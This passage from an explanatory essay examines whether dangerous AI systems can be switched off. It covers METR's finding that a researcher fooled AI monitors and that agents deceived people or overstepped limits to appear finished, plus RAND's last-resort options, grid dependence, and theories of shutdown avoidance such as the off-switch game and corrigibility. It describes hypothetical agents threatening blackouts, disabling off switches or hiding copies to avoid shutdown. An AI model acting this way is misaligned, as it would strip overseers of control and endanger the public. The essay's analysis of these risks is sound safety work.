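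METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to June, concludes that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. They could complete some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, but were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and predicting what an opponent would do, all of which a system would need to survive a determined search.

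Monitoring was also imperfect. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Current models rely on written reasoning for hard tasks, and monitors can read that reasoning, so METR judged that the monitors would be very hard for those models to beat.

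METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.

The assessment depended on the companies' goodwill, since any of them could have withdrawn without public notice. METR also let them redact confidential details. It expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. The assessment's reassuring finding applies to the agents of early 2026 and may already be out of date.

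### Three last resorts

Vermeer, who told Hall that a local cutoff was probably technically trivial, also wrote the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). It supposes that an AI system has spread or is about to spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer looked for measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could take quickly on its own, and examined three.

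#### Electromagnetic pulse

One way to try to destroy the hardware the AI system runs on would be to detonate a nuclear weapon high above the ground. The explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits below. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimeter long, which could destroy small components connected to it.

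Whether it would do so is very uncertain. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field tenfold, and large data centers may be among the better shielded buildings. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them, and how much time is unknown.

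The pulse might disable the electricity grid more reliably than the servers. That would cut the AI system's power, but it would also cripple the people fighting it, and the system might recover from shielded machines or backups. The pulse would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons. It would make sense only if it harmed the AI system's prospects more than humanity's. Vermeer concludes that it may not be a viable option. If the authorities know where the system is running, cutting the power there is likely to be better.

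#### A global internet shutdown

Shutting down the internet would keep the AI system from copying itself further and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

The first uses *routing*, in which networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest international carriers withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those carriers are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI system might set up routes through smaller networks.

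Another target is the *domain name system*, which translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organizations. Nine of these organizations are based in the United States and the others in allied countries, so Vermeer thinks this might be the more manageable approach. However, many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Software can also use numerical addresses directly.

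The authorities could instead disconnect the internet's physical equipment. There are more than 1,000 internet exchanges and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, too many to disable. Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through by satellite, private cable or other routes.

Any of these measures would do great economic damage and could interrupt finance, public safety, industrial control and military communications. None would remove the AI system, because copies cut off from one another would keep running on their own machines, and people would have to find them without using the internet. In the arithmetic above, a successful shutdown stops *n* from growing but may reduce *p*.

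#### AI sent against the rogue system

The remaining option is to release software that spreads to the same machines as the rogue system. Vermeer describes two versions, neither of which exists yet. "Digital vermin" would multiply and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue system. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue system's copies and delete them.

Digital vermin would also take computing power from the machines' legitimate users. Designers could include a kill switch to remove the vermin after the crisis, but the rogue system might find the switch and use it to disable them. Vermeer accepts that the designers might have to leave the switch out.

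An AI sent to hunt down the rogue system may need as much independence as its target to win, and people might then lose control of it too. Restrictions that keep it obedient could make it too weak. But the hunter could run on whole data centers, while the rogue system would have to gather computing power from machines it had broken into.

Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but highly speculative. A pulse or a shutdown affects machines indiscriminately, so it can work without anyone knowing where the copies are, but it also does a lot of damage. An AI tool that hunts the rogue system could spare the other programs on a machine if it could recognize its target. Vermeer thinks even all three together might not be enough, and he puts more weight on prevention and on plans agreed with other countries in advance.

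### Rehearsing the response

Governments would have to choose among such measures without being sure what they were fighting. RAND explored this problem in an exercise that it ran four times from spring 2025, with different participants each time. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise in *Infinite Potential*. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organizations. They played senior members of the National Security Council and had to recommend to the president how to respond.

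The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were under way around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. If it was China, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. The government could hardly mobilize against China while cooperating closely with it, so a wrong guess about the attacker could rule out the right response.

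Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense no matter who was responsible. They proposed strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but they did not know which systems those were and thought the government had little ability to shut them down. Many of the machines belonged to private companies, and some came from abroad.

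In the second part, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide, were taking over factories, and did not communicate. All four groups wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

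That pessimism is weak evidence about real AI systems, because the organizers had written the worldwide spread into the scenario. The exercise is more informative about the people who would have to respond. Even experienced officials lacked a plan, and their first decision depended on who or what was responsible, which took a week to establish. At the copying speed Air and colleagues measured, more than a hundred copies could be made one after another in that time.

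A player in a different tabletop game, held in Washington, recalled a worse outcome. The AI system in that game went rogue so obviously that the players agreed to shut it down internationally and unplugged all the servers. It took them a few months to secure everything, and by then a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players judged that they had lost. They had also switched off every other AI system that might have been able to compete with it.

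## When essential services depend on the system

Players in a tabletop game can order every server switched off without losing any real services. If AI systems were scheduling power plants, checking payments and directing ambulances, the same order would interrupt those services, even if every system stopped as soon as it was told to. Such dependence can make people reluctant to use a switch that works, and it could also let a system threaten them with the loss of those services.

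### Collateral failure, lock-in and hostage-taking

The simplest risk of depending on the system is that essential services fail when it is switched off. Even if the grid company's scheduling agent stops when ordered to, the shutdown can cause a blackout once the agent's last schedule runs out. How long the blackout lasts depends on whether anything can replace the agent.

*Lock-in* means that no working substitute is left. The dispatchers who used to write the schedules may have retired, and the company may have let the license for its old scheduling software lapse. A shutdown is then almost certain to cause collateral failure, which lasts until someone builds a replacement. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate decisions to AI are not necessarily disempowered, because they may keep real authority over the decisions, a way to replace the system, and institutions that can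 revise the arrangement. A company can lose its way to replace the system through ordinary cost-cutting, even if the AI system does nothing to make itself indispensable.

*Hostage-taking* means that the system uses people's dependence on it to threaten them. The agent might tell the control room that it will take plants offline unless the company withdraws the shutdown order. It would have to threaten more than the loss of its services, because the company accepted that loss when it gave the order. For example, it could threaten to damage equipment, or to stop without warning on the coldest evening of the year instead of handing over gradually in spring as the company had planned.

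Dependence on a system increases the harm it could do by retaliating, but may reduce what it would gain by doing so. People who cannot do without the system will hesitate to switch it off anyway, so it has less need to threaten them.

### Processes that can stop and processes that must keep running

Engineers design many industrial plants to have a *safe state*, a condition the plant can reach quickly and remain in with little further control. In a refinery's emergency shutdown, valves cut off the oil and fuel, and a flare burns excess pressurized gas. Many of these valves have springs that move them to the safe position if they lose power or their control signal. If someone disconnected an AI system that ran the refinery, the owner might lose days or weeks of production, but the emergency equipment could make the plant safe without the AI.

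An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down safely until it lands, so its designers give it several flight computers and simpler backup controls to keep it controllable if one computer fails.

A power grid also has to keep running, because generation must match demand from moment to moment. According to CSIS's *AI for the Grid*, operators manage the grid's condition continuously. In North America, the current alternates at 60 cycles a second when generation and demand are in balance. Too much generation raises this frequency and too little lowers it. If the frequency moves too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which can turn a local fault into a widespread blackout.

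The danger of switching off an AI system depends more on its job than on the industry it works in. A refinery might use AI only to save fuel, and a grid operator might use it to forecast tomorrow's wind. Neither would face an emergency if that system stopped. The danger depends on how long the process can run safely without the AI and how long people need to take over.

After the scheduling agent is switched off, the grid company can follow its last schedule for up to an hour. The shutdown causes little disruption if dispatchers can write a new schedule by hand in 20 minutes, but if they need three hours, part of the city may lose power. An AI system that adjusted the generators every few seconds would leave no time for a handover, so its substitute would have to be running before the shutdown.

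### The stopping threshold

Whether to stop a system that may be dangerous depends on the cost of stopping as well as the danger. Let *p* be the probability that the system will cause a catastrophe if it continues, *L* the loss from that catastrophe, and *C* the cost of stopping. If a stop would reliably prevent the catastrophe, people who want to minimize the expected loss should stop the system when

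*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose stopping the system would do 10 units of harm, and leaving it running could do 1,000 units of harm that stopping it would prevent. Stopping it is then justified if the chance of the larger harm is above 1 percent. A tested backup that cuts the harm from stopping to 1 unit lowers that threshold to 0.1 percent.

Suppose an alert leads the company to put the probability at 0.5 percent, which makes the expected loss from continuing 5. Stopping costs 10 without the backup, so the company should let the agent run. The backup reduces that cost to 1, so the company should stop the agent instead, which saves it 4 on this alert. If such alerts came once every ten years, they alone would make the backup worth up to 0.4 a year.

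The threshold can also rise without anyone deciding that it should. In this invented example, the loss from a catastrophe stays at 1,000 while the company comes to rely more on the agent:

| Change at the company | Cost of stopping | Stop if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The old software still runs, and dispatchers practice with it | 1 | 0.1% |
| The company ends the practice sessions to save money | 3 | 0.3% |
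| The company retires the old software | 10 | 1% |
| Neighboring utilities adopt the same agent, so none can help during a shutdown | 50 | 5% |

Each change may look sensible to the manager who approves it. Together, they mean the company should tolerate fifty times as much risk before stopping the agent, although nobody has proposed a riskier safety policy. This threshold would not rise if the loss the agent could cause grew as fast as the loss from stopping it, as it might if every new task gave the agent more ability to do harm. But if the agent could already cause a catastrophe, more dependence mostly increases the loss from stopping it.

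The rule assumes that stopping the system will prevent the catastrophe. If the chance of that is only 50 percent, the threshold doubles. The rule also assumes that whoever decides counts the whole loss. A company that would bear only 100 of the 1,000, and considered only its own losses, would use a threshold of 10 percent instead of the public's 1 percent. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe to a tenth of a percent. A low threshold is useful in practice because it lets an operator act on weak evidence, without first having to convince others that the danger is real.

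Hostage-taking raises the expected loss from stopping an agent. Suppose the agent threatens extra damage of 20 and the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it would carry out the threat, perhaps because it has already taken one plant offline. The expected loss from stopping rises from 10 to 20, and the probability of catastrophe that would justify stopping rises from 1 to 2 percent. But the threat is also evidence that the agent is dangerous. A company that had put the probability of catastrophe at 0.5 percent would probably now put it far above 2 percent, so the threat could lead it to shut the agent down. The threat would work better if the threatened damage were close to that of the catastrophe, because then stopping might be as bad as continuing.

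### What sudden outages have done

An AI shutdown that lasted only minutes could disrupt services for days if the systems around it were slow to recover. Slow recovery prolonged one of the largest software outages. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not restart properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-assignment system could not catch up.

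A power grid can also lose many large users of electricity at once, as happened in northern Virginia on 22 July 2026. At 7:56 a.m., part of a high-voltage line came loose from its fitting. Protective equipment isolated the fault in about a twentieth of a second, then tried several times to reconnect the line, as designed. Nearby data centers reacted to the disturbance by switching to their own backup power.

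*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that 2,970 megawatts of demand left the grid in the first wave. This raised the voltage on the remaining lines, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to leave. The overall drop was about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of these preliminary figures. That was nearly 4 percent of demand on the grid that PJM coordinates across a large part of the eastern United States.

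The frequency rose to 60.092 cycles per second. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, where the rules allow 30. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. But its operators had received no warning, and the drop was more than twice the size of earlier ones in Virginia, which were about 1,500 megawatts each.

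The earlier drop, in July 2024, took longer to reverse. According to POWER Magazine, most of the lost demand did not return for hours, and the customers' own equipment did all the disconnecting. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found in its *Incident Review Large Load Loss* that operators had not anticipated the drop. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes NERC comparing such a loss to a large nuclear plant "coming on-line immediately and unexpectedly". Utility Dive reports smaller drops in Ireland, of 74 to 387 megawatts.

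No AI system caused the July 2026 event, and the computers kept running on backup power. But an emergency order that halted many data centers at once could have a similar effect on the grid. The two main clusters in northern Virginia can draw up to about 4,250 and 2,190 megawatts, though they may not reach those peaks at the same time. In the worst case, halting both together could remove about 1.7 times as much demand as the grid lost in July. The real drop would probably be smaller, because idle machines and cooling equipment still use some power. Spreading the halt over several minutes would give grid operators time to reduce generation, but some of the AI system would run for longer.

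Regulators are working on the related problem of keeping data centers connected during brief disturbances. The federal energy regulator has ordered NERC to submit the first binding standards for these sites by the end of 2026. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM each sent the regulator proposals in November. PJM expects the requirements for staying connected to follow in 2027. These requirements could prevent another accidental drop, but they would not by themselves make a deliberate mass shutdown gradual.

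### The models that disappeared in June 2026

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a rare case of a government abruptly cutting off leading AI models. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had released both models three days earlier, and its other models stayed available.

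*Total Recall*, from the technology advisory firm Forrester, says the suspension probably did little damage to businesses, because most had not yet built the models into their products and services. It warns that the next suspension may come later in a model's life, and that the supplier may be legally barred from giving notice. A company can also lose a model it never chose if one of its software suppliers depends on it.

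The order also hurt cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had gone only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work, and Fable 5 was a version of the same model with stronger safeguards. About 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the government to reverse the order, arguing that it took tools away from the people who protect computer systems (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Because the order was meant to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, any protection lost while it was in force should be counted among the harms of stopping the system.

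It is unclear how much protection defenders lost. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the software flaws Fable 5 had found in the test that led to the order. Defenders therefore had substitutes for at least some of the work, although Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a Semafor report that put their number at more than 100. Officials had evidently come to see the model as useful for protecting essential services, but they had left those services without it for two weeks.

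### How much infrastructure AI controls now

AI appears to have little direct control over power grids so far. *Market Insight*, from the analyst firm Verdantix, finds that utilities are quickly adopting AI for forecasting, planning and keeping track of equipment. Security, regulatory and operational risks still limit its use for autonomous real-time control. In *Control Room of the Future*, a talk from a US national laboratory, Choi also describes AI as assisting operators and taking over repetitive tasks, for example through a tool that helps operators interpret alarms. Conventional programs have adjusted generators automatically for decades, but they follow fixed rules and cannot plan how to avoid a shutdown.

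Advice can still cause harm if operators follow it. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by the grid software vendor OATI, warns that one wrong recommendation can cascade into an outage. An operator who accepts every recommendation has also given the AI most of the control, even if a person still carries out each action. A rule that keeps people in charge is therefore weak evidence that they could manage well without the AI.

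Use of AI agents is growing in the wider economy. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter said they were using agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature way of governing them. The survey covers companies in general, so it doesn't measure how many agents run essential services.

Gartner (2026), another advisory firm, predicts that by 2028 misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country. This forecast is not evidence of how much AI controls today. If it came true, it would show that AI could interrupt an essential service by mistake, but not that a system would do so in retaliation or to avoid being switched off.

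### Keeping a shutdown affordable

Most of the remedies work by making a shutdown less disruptive, and each has drawbacks. The easiest is often to find out what depends on the system. Forrester recommends an inventory of every process that relies on one particular model, software that can send work to a different one, and fallback models that companies test before they need them. Models behave differently, so switching may require a good deal of redesign. Anthropic now uses a simple fallback. If a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to the older Opus 4.8, so the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of none.

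Trained staff can keep a service running by hand even when they cannot trust the control software. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and restored the supply by hand within several hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. Keeping that ability means paying for staff who are rarely needed and for drills in which service may be worse than usual. Manual operation also cannot replace a controller that acts many times a second.

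Older software can take over faster than people, but the company has to maintain it, protect it from attack and update it as plants open and close. A backup that nobody has run for two years may fail when it is needed. The backup also has to be independent of the system it replaces. If the scheduling agent and its backup use the same account to reach the plants, revoking that account stops both. A second agent built on the same model may have the same flaw that made the first one dangerous.

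McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organizations to plan for an AI shutdown because one could disrupt their daily work. Geller (2026) reports in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* that a trade group for infrastructure operators gave executives similar advice after recent technology outages. Even with a written plan, the grid company has to switch to the backup and time it to find out how long a handover takes.

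Companies can also limit how much of their operations any one system runs. If no agent may schedule more than a fifth of the plants, the company can stop one and let the others make up part of the loss. The company loses some efficiency, because five separate agents may coordinate less well than one. The limit also helps less if all five run on the same model and the company has to stop them together. The Virginia data centers had no common controller, but they disconnected from the grid together because their equipment reacted similarly to the voltage. Jackson, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, argues that tightly connected systems with little slack make accidents inevitable. Spare capacity and time to respond can make those accidents less damaging, though both look wasteful while everything is working.

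*Staged withdrawal* means moving work away from the system one task at a time, so that a failure at any stage stays small. The grid company might hand one plant to its dispatchers on Monday and two more on Tuesday. This suits a system that is unreliable but not resisting. If the system might resist, the company loses speed and surprise, because the system can see its tasks disappearing days before the final stop. Regular drills would reduce this problem, because if the company moves plants to the backup every month and then returns them, the system can infer little from a handover about whether a permanent shutdown is coming.

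## Why an AI system might avoid being switched off

A gradual handover to human dispatchers works as long as the scheduling agent does not hinder it. The third condition of the retaliation claim is that the system prefers continuing to stopping. Nobody at the grid company would program that preference into the agent, so it needs another explanation. The usual explanation is that a shutdown would interrupt the agent's task, so the agent would prefer to continue even if it had no wish to live.

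### The instrumental argument

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any system that pursues a goal efficiently has reason to seek four things, whatever the goal is: greater efficiency, protection of the goal from changes, more resources, and its own continued operation. According to Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Omohundro started from economics and made no assumptions about machine psychology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the argument in 2012. He called such aims *instrumental values* because they matter only for what they help to bring about, and convergent because they help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.

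The best-known example comes from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who points out that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot given the task of fetching coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling its off switch becomes a step in completing the task.

Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The system chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal.
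2. A shutdown would make that goal less likely to come about.
3. The system can recognize this, and it has some way of making the shutdown less likely or later.
4. Nothing else the system aims at outweighs what it would gain by staying on.

The first two premises give a system a reason to stay on, and the other two lead it to act on that reason. In Chin's example, a chess program that aims only to win has a reason to stay on until the game ends. But an ordinary chess program doesn't know it has an off switch. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, makes this point about MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't prevent them if it did, so its goals don't affect whether it stops. An agent that reads the company's email and can run commands on its own servers could learn of a planned shutdown and try to prevent it.

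### Do real systems fit the premises?

Present models may not fit the first premise. A language model can pursue one aim in one conversation and the opposite aim in the next, depending on its instructions. But the argument only requires a goal that lasts as long as the task. For example, an agent repairing a company's forecasting software overnight has a goal that a shutdown would interrupt. Unstable goals do make long-term resistance less likely, such as hiding a copy in January in case of a shutdown in June.

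An AI system could also avoid shutdown without reasoning about it. Chin relays a suggestion from Palisade Research that training on mathematics and programming mainly rewards the correct final answer, so models learn to get around whatever blocks them. A shutdown script would then be another obstacle. Such a habit would probably be less flexible than a plan, but it could appear even when the system gains nothing by staying on.

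Training might even lead a system to value a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies systems that learn what people value from the choices they make. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to stay healthy, and common training methods do not distinguish between the two. In the paper's simplest example, a system that puts even a little value on an intermediate step stays at that step forever and never reaches the goal. Similarly, if training consistently favored actions that kept a system running, the system might come to value running in itself. The paper does not cover this case, but if it occurred, the second premise would be unnecessary.

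Short tasks weaken the second premise. A robot that has delivered the coffee loses nothing if someone then switches it off, and an agent whose work ends at five o'clock gains nothing by running longer. Time limits are therefore a real safeguard, though an agent that is only 99 percent sure the coffee arrived might stay on to check. Time limits also don't suit the many valuable jobs that have no end. The grid needs a new schedule every hour, so the scheduling agent always has another task that a shutdown would interrupt.

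Other instances may also carry on pursuing the goal after one is switched off. If the company closes the eastern site, the western instances keep scheduling the plants, and the eastern ones have no instrumental reason to object. They might even have reason to welcome a more capable successor with the same goal. Under the instrumental argument, a system protects a copy only as a way of protecting the pursuit of its goal. But if the company stops every instance because the agent has been pursuing the wrong goal, no copy will carry on the work and a corrected successor will aim at something else, which Omohundro's reasoning gives the system grounds to prevent.

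The fourth premise is the most disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on might serve one of them and damage the rest. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing its goals and how it weighs them, and Bostrom's thesis specifies neither. Thorstad is mainly concerned with agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Such a catastrophe would set back many goals, so an agent would need unusual goals to go ahead anyway. This argument is weaker for smaller harms, such as a blackout in one city, which would hinder few of the goals an agent might have.

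Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals favor staying on. Thorstad examines a result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which builds on work by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Krakovna and Kramár start with any goal under which shutting down is the best choice, then swap the value it gives to being off with the value it gives to some other state that the agent can keep returning to. A sufficiently patient agent with the resulting goal would stay on. If there are ten such states, every goal that favors shutdown has ten counterparts that favor staying on.

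The count matters only if training is equally likely to produce each of these goals, which Thorstad considers implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one before, and the number of other things they could do with the snake hardly affects how likely they are to take it. Trained models also apply what they have learned to new situations, though imperfectly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that Turner's theorem describes what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values, which is little evidence of what it will do with the values it has.

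The argument therefore identifies a pressure to avoid being switched off in systems that pursue goals over long periods and understand their situation. Experiments are needed to determine how strong that pressure is compared with whatever else a system has learned.

### The off-switch game

The fourth premise can also fail by design. If a system aims to do whatever benefits a person but is unsure what that is, the person's decision to switch it off gives it useful information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this idea as a game between a human and a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. Both players receive the same payoff, the action's value to the human, but only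 the human knows that value.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its choices then have these expected values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The robot gains 4 by deferring instead of acting, because the human's veto removes an expected loss of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does better whenever it thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The robot therefore has no reason to disable the switch or to switch itself off first.

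Real people make mistakes, so suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*. Acting at once is worth 2, so deferring is better only if *e* is below 0.4. If the human decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 1, and the robot would do better to ignore the switch.

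The threshold of 0.4 equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, and in this example the two are equal at any level of confidence. If *q* is the probability that the action is good, acting is worth 20*q* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*q* − 10*e*, so deferring is better when *e* is less than 1 − *q*.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Deferring beats acting if the human errs less than |
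|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never |

A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by deferring to a human, and does worse if the human ever errs. Sometimes people would want the robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong is dangerous, because it bypasses the human exactly when the switch is needed. A system that learns more about what people want may become more confident without becoming correct.

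The simple version of the model assumes that the human errs equally often in every case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to defer on important decisions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

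Thorstad uses the same mechanism to argue against the pessimists. An urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that cares about the outcome should become more willing to shut down. All of this depends on the system aiming to benefit people. If the scheduling agent cares only about meeting demand at the lowest cost, it learns from a stop order that the company is displeased, which has no bearing on its goal. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds that people must be able to judge when a system should stop, and must then act on that judgment even if it means giving up the system's benefits.

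### What the human cannot see

The human in the off-switch game knows everything relevant to the decision. In practice, an AI agent may have read thousands of log files that nobody else has opened. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) studies what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't.

In their example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The assistant has obtained some code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

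| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission, a human with version 1.0 refuses because running the code has an average payoff of −1, while a human with version 2.0 agrees because the average is +2. The average payoff over all four cases is then 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The human then agrees on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0, and the average rises to 1.75.

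The assistant in this example has exactly the same goal as the human, and the human makes no mistakes. The assistant still bypasses the human because asking about legacy code would lead some users to refuse code that would have worked.

Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer to the human without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often, and so can giving the assistant less. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can also make the assistant defer less, although it never lowers the average payoff. If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision.

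These results describe the behavior with the best average outcome in a single decision where asking itself carries no penalty. A company could still require its agent to ask every time. In the example, this would reduce the average payoff from 1.75 to 1, a loss that may be acceptable to keep people in charge.

### Making a system indifferent

*Corrigibility* is a system's disposition to let people correct it or switch it off. Nate Soares and co-authors defined it in 2015 by four requirements. As Thorstad lists them, a corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

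The *shutdown problem* is a narrower task. Thornley defines it as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement makes the problem hard, because a system that does nothing is easy to stop. Chin describes the conflict as between persistence and correction. An agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for long projects, but if it treats every interruption as a setback to overcome, it will also try to overcome a stop order.

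Soares and co-authors examined whether a designer could make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button being pressed. One way is to make up for the value the agent would lose by stopping. If it expects 100 units of value from continuing and 20 from stopping, the designer adds a bonus of 80 that it receives only when someone presses the button. Both outcomes are then worth 100 to the agent, so it has no reason to interfere with the button.

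It also has no reason to keep the button working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarize the 2015 finding as showing that the robot is, at best, indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. An indifferent agent might remove the button just to free a little disk space. The compensation must also be exact. With a bonus of 79, the agent gains slightly by preventing a shutdown, and with a bonus of 81 it gains slightly by causing one. The designer would have to match the bonus to the agent's own estimate of its future reward, which changes as the agent learns.

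Perez describes work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on interruptions during *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A system that people repeatedly interrupt can learn to avoid the interruptions or to seek them, and only some learning methods can be made safe against both.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley proved three theorems that show how general the difficulty is. They concern an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The first theorem states that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it to be pressed will try to make that happen.

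According to the second theorem, an agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often prefer either stopping or continuing. If it is indifferent between the two, even the slightest improvement to one will make it prefer that one.

The third theorem shows that an agent patient enough to be useful will give up value now to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later, and that a more patient agent will give up more. Suppose an agent gains one unit of value for each day it works, faces a shutdown tomorrow, and could win thirty more days by disabling the button. If it values each day half as much as the day before, those thirty days are worth about 1 unit today. If it values each day 99 percent as much as the day before, they are worth about 26. The more patient agent would therefore give up as much as 26 units to disable the button, but it is also the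 only one of the two that would be good at a month-long project.

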